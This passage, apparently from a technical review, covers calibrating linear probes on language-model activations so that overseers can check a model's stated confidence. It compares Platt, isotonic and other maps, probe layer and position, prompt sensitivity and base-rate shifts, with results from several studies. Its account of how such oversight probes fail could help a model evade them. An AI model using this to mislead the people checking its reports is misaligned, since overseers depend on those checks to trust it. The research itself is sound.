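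Overfitting is also why the map needs its own calibration set. On the training answers, the accidental part of the direction looks like real information. If every right training answer scored above every wrong one, Platt scaling on those answers would make the slope steeper and the overconfidence worse. The researcher therefore has to fit the map on answers the probe wasn't trained on, and test it on a third set. All answers to one question belong in the same set, or the probe may recognise the question. When labels are scarce, cross-validation can save some. The researcher trains the probe several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and fits the map to the scores of the left-out answers.

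### Theory for and against Platt scaling

Under the assumptions of Li and Sur, Platt scaling converges to angular calibration as the calibration set grows, without requiring an estimate of the angle. The proof requires the labels to depend on the true logit through a normal cumulative curve, which a sigmoid closely resembles. This is a good reason to use Platt scaling on overfitted linear probes, but only with enough labels. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples and 2,000 inputs, 100 calibration labels were too few for Platt scaling to work properly, while thousands were enough.

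Li and Sur also trained linear classifiers on the frozen internal features of three neural networks, which is close to what a probe does. They simulated the labels so they knew the true probabilities. The table gives the ECE without a map and after fitting one to 100 or 500 labels.

| Data | Training labels / inputs | No map | Platt, 100 | Isotonic, 100 | Platt, 500 | Isotonic, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
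| Images | 300 / 512 | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| Newsgroup posts | 800 / 384 | 0.139 | 0.093 | 0.111 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| Molecules | 800 / 768 | 0.139 | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.029 |

Both maps helped every time, and more labels helped further. Platt scaling had a lower ECE than isotonic regression in 10 of 12 comparisons, including those on three older datasets tested in the same way. But the simulated labels came from a logistic model, which suits Platt scaling, so its advantage may be smaller on real answers.

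More labels don't help a Platt map if the true relation between logit and probability has a different shape. Suppose a probe's logits take the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often. Answers with a negative logit are right 20 percent of the time, and answers with a positive logit 80 percent of the time, whatever the size of the logit. The best Platt map has a slope of 0.585 and gives probabilities of 0.15, 0.36, 0.64 and 0.85. Its ECE would be about 0.11 even with a million labels. Isotonic regression would converge to the correct 0.20 and 0.80. Rossellini and colleagues make the same point with a probe-like forecast that takes four values and stays miscalibrated after Platt scaling, even with infinite data.

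Rossellini and colleagues also prove a bound on the cutoff calibration error of isotonic regression that holds for any data distribution. For each interval of predictions, this measure averages the outcome minus the prediction over all cases, counting cases outside the interval as zero. The cutoff calibration error is the largest absolute value of this average over all possible intervals. For n calibration labels, it is at most (30 + 2√(2 log(2/δ)))/√n with probability 1 − δ.

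For 95 percent certainty, the bound is about 35/√n, where n is the number of labels. With 100 labels the bound is 3.5, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1. Getting the bound down to 0.05 would take about 500,000 labels. Isotonic regression usually does far better than this worst case, but the guarantee is no reason to prefer it when labels are few.

### Results on language-model probes

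Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested calibration with very few labels. They took 500 questions from a medical exam set, paired each with its correct answer and one wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. They then asked four small models of 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was medically correct, and read the activation at the last token of the question. The probes were logistic regressions with a fixed penalty on large weights, 2,304 to 4,096 inputs, and only 800 training examples, all in the textbook style.

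Mishra and colleagues used 100 held-out examples to fit each map and another 100 to test it. The table gives the ECE averaged over the four models.

| | Raw | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four styles | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |
| Textbook style only | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |

The raw scores were badly overconfident, as expected from probes with several times more weights than labels. For one statistics question, a probe gave 1.000 to the wrong answer and 0.003 to the correct one. Platt scaling moved these to 0.795 and 0.249, so the scores were less extreme but the wrong answer still scored higher. The probes ranked answers moderately well, with an average AUROC of 0.775 in the textbook style.

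Mishra and colleagues attribute the weaker result of isotonic regression to overfitting, but it nearly matched Platt scaling in the textbook style with the same number of labels, so the change of wording must also matter. They also stress that only one of the 16 combinations of model and style had an ECE below 0.05 after Platt scaling, but 100 test examples are too few for a threshold that strict. On a test set of that size, a perfectly calibrated probe with scores spread evenly over ten bins would show an ECE of about 0.10 from sampling noise alone. The ECE of 0.086 in the textbook style may therefore be close to perfect calibration, while a raw ECE of 0.231 is clearly too high to be noise.

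Probes without a separate map do much better when they are trained on more labels. Radharapu and colleagues trained their Brier probes on judges that reason in writing before they give a verdict. They had 12,700 pairs of responses for correctness and 10,200 for human preference, split them into training and test sets in three ways, and averaged the results. The table gives the range of ECE over six judges based on Llama and Qwen models.

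| | Probe | Stated confidence | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.018–0.075 | 0.074–0.213 | 0.109–0.261 |
| Human preference | 0.039–0.093 | 0.120–0.195 | 0.065–0.310 |

Majority vote here means the share of ten sampled verdicts that agree with the most common one. It took about ten times as much computation as the probe and beat it only for the two Qwen judges on human preference. The judges had to express their uncertainty in words before the verdict, so the probes could also draw on that text. These results are for test pairs from the same source as the training pairs. On one easier benchmark from another source, the probes did worse than stated confidence.

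Training a probe with Brier loss doesn't guarantee calibration, even on familiar data. For a seventh judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's ECE was 0.119 on correctness and 0.171 on preference. On correctness, the share of sampled verdicts that agreed was slightly better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.098.

Ordinary cross-entropy training can work just as well. Without a separate map, the TriviaQA probes of Xi and colleagues had an ECE of 0.015 for Qwen and 0.023 for Ministral on new questions, compared with 0.178 and 0.247 for the models' stated confidence. They used separate validation questions to choose the strength of the penalty. Since the penalty controls the size of the logits, this choice probably had some of the same effect as temperature scaling.

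*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with signals from a model's output, both before and after Platt scaling. The probes read the last token of Qwen3.5-9B's completed answers, halfway through the model's layers. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network with two hidden layers.

| Signal | ECE, raw | ECE, Platt | Brier, raw | Brier, Platt |
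|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |

Platt scaling improved the ECE of the output-based signals more than that of the probes. Stated confidence had a much worse ECE than the linear probe before scaling and a much better one after. The linear probe still had the best Brier score after scaling. The Brier score also rewards separating right answers from wrong ones, and no map can add information that a signal lacks. Entropy did so badly before scaling partly because it is higher for answers that are less likely to be right, so Platt scaling could fix most of the problem with a negative slope.

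A low ECE after scaling can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a signal gives 0.70 to every answer in two equal-sized datasets, and the model is right 90 percent of the time in one and 50 percent in the other. The signal is perfectly calibrated over both datasets combined but off by 20 points in each. Shi and colleagues found this pattern in output-based signals from several commercial models. After they fitted a map to all datasets at once, the pooled ECE was 0.04 to 0.09, while the ECE within single datasets stayed at 0.14 to 0.18. If the overseers' 0.70 comes from a map like this, it may be far off for the kind of question they asked.

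### Choosing a method

The clearest difference between the good and bad raw results is the number of training labels per weight. Mishra and colleagues had at most one label for every three weights, while Xi and colleagues had about 10,000 labels for several thousand weights and tuned a penalty on new questions. The type of loss seems to matter less, since both cross-entropy and the Brier score produced well-calibrated probes. But the tasks and models also differ, and the poor result for GPT-OSS-20B shows that a probe can be poorly calibrated even with many labels.

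| Method | Numbers to fit | When to choose it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Very few labels, and only the size of the logits is wrong | Can't correct an overall bias |
| Platt scaling | 2 | About a hundred labels or more, especially after class balancing | Lasting error if the curve has the wrong shape |
| Beta calibration | 3 | Hundreds of labels, with different errors at high and low scores | Less stable than Platt scaling |
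| Histogram binning | One per bin | Thousands of labels, and a need for simple, checkable numbers | Jumps between bins and ties within them |
| Isotonic regression | Set by the data | Thousands of labels, and a reliability diagram with bends or plateaus | False certainty at the ends |
| Training alone, with a tuned penalty | All the probe's weights | Several labels per weight | Miscalibration that nobody notices without a test |

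The label counts are rough guides. With a few hundred labels, Platt scaling is the safest default, because it can correct both overconfidence and an overall bias. A researcher with more labels can fit several maps and keep the one with the lowest Brier score or log loss on held-out answers. Choosing by ECE would be a mistake, because a map that assigns the base rate to every answer also has a low ECE.

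Whatever the method, the fitted probability has a margin of error. In the overseers' example, if they fitted a Platt map to 100 independent answers, the 95 percent interval around their estimate of 70 percent would run from roughly 56 to 81 percent, even if the curve had exactly the right shape. They therefore couldn't use the probe to show that a stated confidence of 60 or 80 percent was wrong. With 1,000 answers, the interval would narrow to about 66 to 74 percent.

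## How layer, token position and prompt change a probe's output

The interval of 66 to 74 percent covers only the error from fitting the calibration map. It applies only if the overseers' probe still reads the same layer at the same token position and the prompt has the same format as in the calibration set. If any of these changes, the probe receives a different vector and returns a different logit.

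Such a change can affect the ranking, the probability scale or both. The table shows what would happen in the overseers' example if a new prompt raised every logit by 1, or halved the gap between right and wrong answers, with the spread and the base rate unchanged.

| | Mean logit, right | Mean logit, wrong | AUROC | Old map at logit 2.0 | Correct probability at logit 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
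| Original prompt | 1.3 | −0.7 | 0.76 | 70% | 70% |
| All logits rise by 1 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 70% | 59% |
| Gap between groups halves | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.64 | 70% | 60% |

In the second row, the AUROC is unchanged, so a researcher who checked only the ranking would miss the shift in logits. An answer that used to have a logit of 2.0 now has 3.0, which the old map converts to 79 percent instead of 70. Refitting the map lowers its constant from −0.15 to −0.65 and fully corrects this. In the third row, refitting restores calibration but not the lost information that separated right from wrong answers, and the probabilities move towards 50 percent.

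### Layer

Xi and colleagues tested 1,760 probe configurations for Qwen3-14B and 1,496 for Ministral-3-8B. They varied the layer, the penalty on large weights, and whether the probe read the residual stream (the running total that every layer adds to) or the output of the MLP, a component of each layer. Ranking and calibration were best on a plateau at about 60 to 65 percent of the model's depth, roughly layers 21 to 27 of 40 in Qwen and 20 to 24 of 34 in Ministral. The choice between residual stream and MLP hardly mattered. Averaged over four test sets, Qwen's best probes of each kind had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.046 and 0.048.

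Other searches also favour the middle of the network. Sarfati and colleagues tested all 36 layers of a forecasting model and got the best ranking from layers 19 to 24. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) found the lowest ECE around layers 16 to 24 in five open models, with worse calibration in the final layers. However, Kale averages by layer number, which combines different relative depths, since layer 24 is 75 percent of the way through a 32-layer model and 60 percent of the way through a 40-layer one. Mishra and colleagues tested every second layer and found that about half of those tested, typically eight layers, were statistically tied with the best.

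Any layer on the plateau is therefore usually good enough for ranking. Raw scores, however, can't be compared directly across layers or models, because they depend on the size of the activations and of the probe's weights. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports truthfulness scores without a sigmoid, each at the layer where that model's score rose most sharply. The score was 41.87 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B. A sigmoid would turn these into 1.00 and 0.53, but that doesn't mean that Gemma is certain and Llama is guessing.

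Early layers have a more serious problem that a test on familiar data can miss. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, these probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they scored nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. A calibration map fitted to the plain statements would give those false statements high probabilities.

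The problem disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 7, a direction that reverses when a statement is negated accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variation in the activations, and a direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements accounted for about 10 percent. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33 percent, and in later layers the second accounted for more. Poulis and colleagues also found that the truth of arithmetic and counting statements became readable at much later layers than the truth of simple facts, so a layer chosen using simple facts may be too early for arithmetic.

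### What early probes detect

Ghosh and colleagues compared the depth at which probes become informative for recall and for reasoning. They fixed their hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before running the experiment. They tested five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six groups of questions, three on factual recall and three on mathematics. Each combination of model and question group had 500 questions. The probes read the last token of the prompt and predicted agreement among ten sampled answers, not whether the answers were correct.

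Ghosh and colleagues counted a probe as informative once its AUROC reached 0.65. In their planned test of five depths, probes became informative 13.6 percentage points of depth later for reasoning than for recall. This was borderline evidence, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 5 times in 100. After seeing this result, they tested 21 depths and required two consecutive depths to reach 0.65. In the 24 combinations that passed their checks, probes became informative at an average depth of 6.8 percent for recall and 28.1 percent for reasoning. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000, but the finer test deserves less weight because it wasn't planned in advance.

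The gap also varies by type of question and comes mainly from grade-school word problems. Without them, the overall gap shrinks from 21.3 points to 12.6. Probes became informative at 30 to 60 percent of depth on the word problems and at 5 to 15 percent on the hardest competition problems.

An early signal may come from the wording of the question rather than from anything the model has worked out. Ghosh and colleagues trained a classifier on the words of the question alone, giving more weight to words that are rare in other questions. At the depth where the probe first became informative, this classifier ranked questions better than the probe in 12 of the 24 combinations, including 9 of the 11 on recall, and tied in one more. At their best layers, the probes beat the classifier in all 11 recall combinations, with an average AUROC of 0.88 against 0.81. That comparison somewhat favours the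 probes, because the best of 21 layers scores highest partly by chance.

A probe that relies on the wording of questions can be perfectly calibrated. If the model answers 70 percent of questions about minor footballers correctly, a probe that returns 0.70 for all such questions is right on average. But it would also return 0.70 for the footballers about whom the model reliably answers correctly. If the model stated 95 percent confidence for one of them, the gap would only show that the probe doesn't distinguish between footballers. Overseers can check for this by training a word-based classifier on the same labels and measuring how much the probe improves on its predictions.

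### Equally good probes that disagree

A wide plateau also means many probes look equally good. For each model, Xi and colleagues found 40 probe configurations whose Brier scores on held-out trivia questions were within 0.005 of the best. They tested these probes on three other sets of factual questions. For Qwen, the table gives the ECE of the probe they had chosen, the worst of the 40 probes, and the model's stated confidence.

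| Test set | Chosen probe | Worst of 40 | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions (facts about named entities) | 0.014 | 0.079 | 0.529 |
| NQ-open (questions from web searches) | 0.078 | 0.164 | 0.436 |
| SimpleQA (deliberately hard facts) | 0.075 | 0.132 | 0.661 |

Even the worst of the 40 was much better calibrated than the stated confidence, so Xi and colleagues' main result doesn't depend on a lucky choice. But an 8-point difference in average error is large when the question is whether 70 percent should be 60 or 80, and the results on the trivia questions didn't predict it.

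A small change of layer within the plateau can also affect calibration. Xi and colleagues first chose their probes using validation questions from three datasets, and later used only trivia questions. For Ministral, this moved the chosen probe from layer 21 to layer 20 and made the penalty somewhat stronger. The ECE on EntityQuestions rose from 0.024 to 0.043, while the Brier score barely changed, from 0.091 to 0.095.

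The probes probably disagree because the training data don't fully determine their weights. Qwen's activations have 5,120 numbers, and many combinations of them hardly vary from one trivia question to the next. Two probes can weight such a combination very differently and still return nearly the same scores on trivia, but their scores diverge on questions where the combination does vary.

A Brier tolerance of 0.005 also allows sizeable errors on single answers, even on familiar questions. Suppose one probe always gives the best available probability, and a second adds random error with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. The second probe's Brier score is worse by the variance of that error, 0.07², or about 0.005, so it would still count as equally good. Two probes with independent errors of this size would typically differ by about 10 points.

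Training the same configuration from several random seeds doesn't measure this spread. Xi and colleagues average three seeds, but a logistic regression with a penalty on its weights has a single best solution, so the three probes will be nearly identical unless the seed also changes the training data.

### Token position and pooling

Kale used nine datasets to compare probes applied before a model answered with probes applied afterwards. Each model had to predict its chance of success before solving a problem, then give the probability that its answer was right after solving it. The probes read the last token of the prompt for each estimate.

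| | AUROC before solving | AUROC after solving |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.756 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.628 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.668 |

Calibration also improved, with the ECE for factual recall falling from 0.161 to 0.104. The later reading takes more than twice as much computation, because the model must write its answer first. Kale therefore trained another probe on the early activations to predict the late probe's score. For factual recall, this raised the early AUROC to 0.731 and lowered the ECE to 0.133, about half of the improvement from using the later reading. One likely reason is that a graded score is a less noisy target than a single mark of right or wrong.

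Reading the probe later in the response helps less if the prompt has already settled the answer. In the forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied, probes at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76, and the probe they finally used, which reads late in the response, reached 0.756. When they made a larger model from the same family answer without reasoning, on 67 percent of questions it gave the answer it most often reached with reasoning. Its prompts usually contain news articles about the question, so the model has much of the relevant evidence from the start.

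Xi and colleagues tried seven token positions or averages, from the end of the reasoning to the stated number. Only the last token before the answer was both stable across models, datasets and sampling temperatures and always close to the best score. The positions around the stated number are also a poor choice for comparison with stated confidence. An activation at the number reflects which number the model wrote, so a probe there could agree with the stated confidence simply by decoding that number.

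A bug can also make the code read the wrong position, so this is worth checking. An early version of Ghosh and colleagues' program kept recording after the prompt ended, so readings meant to come from before the answer included activations from the model's output. They fixed this and added an automatic test. They also trained probes on the last token before the first layer, when it has not yet received any information from the rest of the question. A probe there should do no better than chance, so they discarded a combination in which it had an AUROC of 0.634.

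A probe can pool the activations at many token positions instead of using only one. Sarfati and colleagues compare three ways of pooling the activations x₁ to x_N at N tokens.

- Mean pooling takes the plain average, (x₁ + … + x_N) / N.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average. Training finds a vector q, and the weight of token i is proportional to e^(q·xᵢ), so tokens that resemble q count for more.
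- Covariance pooling uses training to find two sets of k directions. It multiplies each token's value along every direction in the first set by its value along every direction in the second, and averages the products over the tokens. The resulting k × k numbers show which features of the activations tend to occur together.

The probe then applies a linear readout to the result. With mean or attention pooling, this equals applying the readout to every token and averaging the logits, with attention pooling taking a weighted average. Suppose three tokens have logits of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. Mean pooling gives 2.0, or a score of 0.88. Attention pooling with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 gives 4.1, or a score of 0.98. Both are valid raw scores, but each pooling method needs its own map from score to probability.

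In the forecasting model, attention and covariance probes ranked answers equally well, but the attention probes were persistently overconfident and the covariance probes were much better calibrated. This pattern may not hold for other models, since an attention probe at layer 18 of GLM-4.5-Air had an ECE of 0.102, close to the best ECE of any probe, 0.097. These figures are for raw scores, so a calibration map might remove much of the difference between pooling methods. Researchers who plan to fit a map can choose the method by how well it separates right from wrong answers.

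With mean pooling, the scale of a probe's output depends on the length of the text, which a single map to probabilities can't correct for. One decisive token with a logit of 5 adds 0.5 to an average over ten tokens, but only 0.005 to an average over a thousand. A map fitted to short answers may therefore be badly off for long ones.

### Prompt and wording

A probe's probability for an answer should rise when the prompt supplies evidence for that answer. But it also shifts with changes to the prompt that are irrelevant to whether the answer is true.

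An earlier study, *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how far a probe's probability for one statement changes when another statement comes before it in Llama 2 and OLMo models. To separate the effect of relevant evidence from that of irrelevant text, it then replaced the first statement with an unrelated one or with random characters. In an invented example, a probe gives "The children are wet" a probability of 0.60 by itself, 0.80 after a sentence about children playing in water, and 0.70 after random characters. The random characters then have half the effect of the relevant sentence. The study's probes generally responded to relevant statements, but contexts that should have made no difference often changed their output too. The kind of error depended on the layer, the model and the data.

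Instructions in a prompt can change which direction in activation space separates true statements from false ones. Poulis and colleagues trained probes under five prompt templates. One contained only the statement, and the other four added a request to judge it, for example with "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. They compared the probes' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For simple facts, the probe trained on bare statements was almost at right angles to those trained with an instruction. The four probes trained with instructions were closely aligned with each other, even though their prompts were worded differently.

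Leaving "Answer:" off the end of the template produced a direction close to that for bare statements, even though the prompt still asked whether the statement was correct. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. The word "Answer" alone doesn't explain the effect, because templates that ended in "Answer:" but began with an irrelevant phrase changed the direction less than real requests for a judgement did.

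The angle between two probes can exaggerate their disagreement because, as with the 40 probes above, their weights can differ a lot in combinations of activations that hardly vary in the data. When Poulis and colleagues applied probes trained on bare arithmetic statements to the instructed prompts, the probes ranked statements less well, but their performance didn't collapse. For simple facts, performance dropped sharply at certain layers, and for counting statements the loss was consistently large. A probe trained on statements with an explicit request for a judgement may therefore do worse on ordinary conversations without one.

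Mishra and colleagues kept the request the same and changed only the style of the medical question and answer. On patients' questions, clinical notes and internet slang, the AUROC of their textbook-trained probes fell by 0.095 on average, from 0.775 to 0.68. Clinical notes, with their fragments and abbreviations, were hardest for all four models. The average drop was similar (0.079) when a language model from another developer rewrote the questions.

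The scale of the probe's scores changed much more than their ranking. For each style, Mishra and colleagues found the cutoff that best separated correct from incorrect answers. For one model, it ranged from 0.04 in one style to 1.00 in another, or from −3.2 to above 5 in logits. Half of the answers in each test set were correct by design, so the best cutoff is roughly the score at which an answer has a 50 percent chance of being correct. A score of 0.10 was therefore evidence that an answer was correct in one style, while a score of 0.98 was evidence that it was incorrect in another.

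Some of this range is noise, because each cutoff comes from only 200 examples. These probes were also badly overconfident, with many scores close to 0 or 1, so a modest change in the activations could move a score across most of the scale. A better-trained probe would probably vary less. Even so, a map fitted only to textbook questions would be useless for that model on questions in some of the other styles.

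Training on all four styles recovered an average of 0.061 AUROC on the three styles other than textbook prose and lowered AUROC on textbook prose by at most 0.03. The gain may not come from the variety of styles, because a probe trained only on patients' questions did about as well across the four styles, with an AUROC of 0.728 compared with 0.729 for the probe trained on all four.

Even a well-calibrated probe can be sensitive to prompt format. Xi and colleagues trained a probe on multiple-choice questions with shuffled options, then asked each test question in four option orders. The probe's ECE was only 0.030, but its probability for the same question varied between orders with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, after they removed sampling noise. Some of this variation may be a real change in the model's chance of answering correctly, since option order can affect which option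 it picks. The model's stated confidence varied by less than 2 points, mostly because it was near 90 percent for almost every answer. Stated confidence also depends on how the prompt asks for it.

Sampling temperature also affects a probe's calibration, at least for some models. Xi and colleagues applied probes chosen for a temperature of 0.6 to answers generated at 1.5. For Qwen, the average ECE was 0.043, about the same as the 0.047 of a probe chosen for the higher temperature. For Ministral, it was 0.100, compared with 0.054 for a probe chosen for the higher temperature.

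### Choosing a probe in advance and reporting the spread

The overseers should fix the layer, position, pooling method and penalty before they compare any reading with the model's stated 70 percent. Otherwise they could search through 40 equally good probes until they found one that agreed with the model, or one that didn't. The rule for choosing a layer can also affect research findings. Mishra and colleagues used the test questions to pick the best layer for each style. Under other rules, the average loss from a change of style ranged from 0.080 to 0.160.

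Next, they should fit a separate map for each prompt format, where a format covers the template, the sampling temperature and, where possible, the style of the questions. If labels for a new format are scarce, they can keep the old slope and refit only the constant, which corrects a shift like the one in the second row of the first table. They should also check the AUROC. If it has fallen, the old slope is probably too steep, and they need enough labels to refit both the slope and the constant.

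Researchers should keep several equally good probes, preferably from different layers, and calibrate each one. Suppose five such probes give the answer probabilities of 62, 66, 70, 74 and 78 percent. The average is 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The Brier score of the averaged probability is never worse than the mean of the five probes' Brier scores, because it equals that mean minus the average variance among the five probabilities.

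The reported error should include the spread among the five probes. With 100 calibration answers, the interval from fitting the map was 56 to 81 percent, a standard error of about 6.4 points. If this error is independent of the 6.3-point spread, the two combine to √(6.4² + 6.3²), or 9 points, and the 95 percent interval widens to roughly 52 to 88 percent. With 1,000 calibration answers, the error from fitting the map falls to 2 points, but the combined error is still 6.6 points and the interval runs from 57 to 83 percent. In either case, a stated confidence of 60 or 80 percent would be compatible with the probes. Errors that all five probes share, such as those from relying on the question's wording, would add to the combined error.

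More calibration answers of the same kind would barely narrow the interval, because most of the remaining error comes from the choice of probe. To narrow it, the overseers would need labelled answers on which the five probes disagree, and those are most likely to come from questions unlike the ones used to train the probes.

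## Carrying the probability scale to new kinds of question

A probe can rank answers to a new kind of question well and still give badly wrong probabilities. Suppose the new questions are harder, and at every score there are twice as many wrong answers per right answer as before. The AUROC doesn't change, because right answers outscore wrong ones just as often, but every probability the probe gives is now too high.

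In that example, only the mix of right and wrong answers changed, and that can be corrected exactly. The scores themselves can also shift, which is harder to correct.

### Correcting for a new base rate

Let π be the base rate in the calibration set and π′ the base rate among the new questions. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is right equal the odds from the base rate times a likelihood ratio L, which is how much more common the answer's score is among right answers than among wrong ones:

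p / (1 − p) = π / (1 − π) × L

If L is the same for the new questions, the new odds are π′ / (1 − π′) × L. Dividing one equation by the other removes L. Taking logs, and writing logit p for log(p / (1 − p)), gives the correction:

logit p′ = logit p + logit π′ − logit π

Suppose 73.5 percent of the answers in the overseers' calibration set were right, and the model gets 94.4 percent of the new questions right. The overseers' 70 percent has a logit of 0.85, and the two base rates have logits of 1.02 and 2.82. The corrected logit is 0.85 + 2.82 − 1.02 = 2.65, which is a probability of 93 percent.

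*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) derives this correction for any number of classes. Its example is a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people, although far fewer than half of the population are sick. The correction works because the researchers selected people only by whether they were sick, so sick people in the study resemble sick people elsewhere. Class balancing is similar, since it changes the weight of right and wrong answers without changing the answers.

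L is not guaranteed to stay the same for a new kind of question. Wrong answers about chemistry may have quite different activations from wrong answers about films, and then L changes too.

### From trivia to other facts

Xi and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-14B's answers to TriviaQA, then applied it to other question sets without refitting anything. Its probability scale carried over well to some sets and badly to others. The last column gives the Brier score of a forecaster who, for every answer, states the model's accuracy on that set as the probability that the answer is correct.

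| Test set | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.948 | 0.015 | 0.081 | 0.198 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.913 | 0.014 | 0.097 | 0.196 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.826 | 0.078 | 0.177 | 0.246 |
| SimpleQA | 0.066 | 0.704 | 0.075 | 0.076 | 0.062 |
| MATH-500 | 0.944 | 0.864 | 0.398 | 0.236 | 0.053 |

The probability scale carried over most clearly to EntityQuestions, where the ECE stayed at 0.014 even though accuracy fell from 73 to 27 percent. The base-rate correction would have done harm here by turning an already accurate probability of 70 percent into 23 percent.

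The likely reason is that the probe detects which questions the model can't answer. EntityQuestions has more of these questions, so more answers get low scores, but a given score still corresponds to the same chance of being right. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the inputs change but the chance of being right for a given input doesn't. The base-rate correction is for label shift, where the proportion of right answers changes but the distribution of inputs within the right and wrong groups stays the same.

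Stated confidence didn't carry over in this way, even after recalibration. Xi and colleagues fitted an isotonic map to the stated numbers on TriviaQA, which brought their ECE down to 0.013. On the three other factual sets, the recalibrated numbers had an average ECE of 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe. The map converts every stated 95 percent to the frequency of correct answers at that level on TriviaQA, whether the question is easy or obscure.

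The SimpleQA result is weaker than its ECE suggests. An average error of 7.5 percentage points is large when only 6.6 percent of answers are right, and the scores were most likely too high. The probe's Brier score was worse than the constant's, so an overseer who knew the model's accuracy on these questions would have done better to use that accuracy as the probability for every answer.

The same probe score can correspond to a different probability when the number of answer options changes, even if the subject matter is similar. When Xi and colleagues moved their multiple-choice probe from questions with four options to questions with ten, its ECE rose from 0.030 to 0.089. Guessing may explain part of this rise, because a model that guesses at random is right 25 percent of the time with four options and 10 percent with ten, but its activations might be much the same in both cases.

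Other studies also find that probability scales carry over best between similar tasks. Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting probe had an ECE of 0.044 on questions like those it was trained on and 0.064 on questions from a sports source. It remained better calibrated than stated confidence on both new sources they tried. Yang and colleagues report that their probes worked reasonably well on new datasets in the same domain, but not consistently when moved from factual knowledge to mathematics.

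### From trivia to mathematics

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the trivia probe ranked answers better than it did on NQ-open, but its ECE was 0.398. These figures cover the 70 percent of answers in which the model wrote its confidence in a readable format. Xi and colleagues attribute the high ECE to the difference in accuracy, since they fitted the scale where 73 percent of answers were right and applied it where 94 percent were. Their published accuracy and ECE imply that this can't be the whole explanation. The following steps are an inference from those figures, not a result they report.

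1. Suppose only the base rate had changed. Right answers score higher on average than wrong ones, so a set with more right answers would have a higher average score, or at least no lower one. The average would therefore be at least 0.735, the base rate in the probe's training data.
2. Every score would then be too low, because the correction adds the same positive amount to every logit. When all the errors have the same direction, the ECE equals the accuracy minus the average score. It could be at most 0.944 − 0.735, or about 0.21.
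3. The actual ECE was nearly twice that, so the scores must have moved as well.

The cap of 0.21 is loose, because it would apply only to a probe that couldn't separate right from wrong answers at all. Judging by its Brier score on TriviaQA, the probe's average score there was about 0.89 for right answers and 0.30 for wrong ones. If 94.4 percent of the answers had been right, the overall average would have been 0.86 and the ECE about 0.09.

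The published figures also imply that the average score on MATH-500 was between about 0.55 and 0.66. The gap between accuracy and average score can't exceed the ECE, so the average was at least 0.944 − 0.398, or about 0.55. The upper limit depends on how many scores could have been too high, since those add to the ECE while narrowing the gap. In any bin, the average score can exceed the share of right answers by at most the share of wrong answers. Only 5.6 percent of all answers were wrong, so scores that were too high added at most 0.056 to the ECE. The gap was therefore at least 0.398 − 2 × 0.056, or about 0.29, which puts the average at no more than 0.66. This is below the average of about 0.73 on trivia, even though the model was right far more often on MATH-500.

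Even with the true accuracy, the base-rate correction would have fixed only part of this. It would have raised an average score of 0.55 to at most 0.88, and an average of 0.66 to at most 0.92, both still below 0.944.

Here, an overseer who compared the model's stated confidence with probabilities from the trivia scale would have wrongly concluded that the model was overconfident by 24 points or more. The stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.045, so it averaged at least 90 percent, which was about right. It was well calibrated because the model was nearly always right and nearly always said it was sure. It ranked answers much worse than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.638.

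### Judges, compliance rules and medical exams

Radharapu and colleagues tested their judge probes on two benchmarks from new sources. JudgeBench has 620 pairs of correct and incorrect responses on subjects such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, many of them from ordinary chat, and is easier for the judges. The table shows the range of ECE across the same six Llama and Qwen judges.

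| | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 0.048–0.135 | 0.107–0.263 |
| RewardBench | 0.067–0.190 | 0.007–0.078 |

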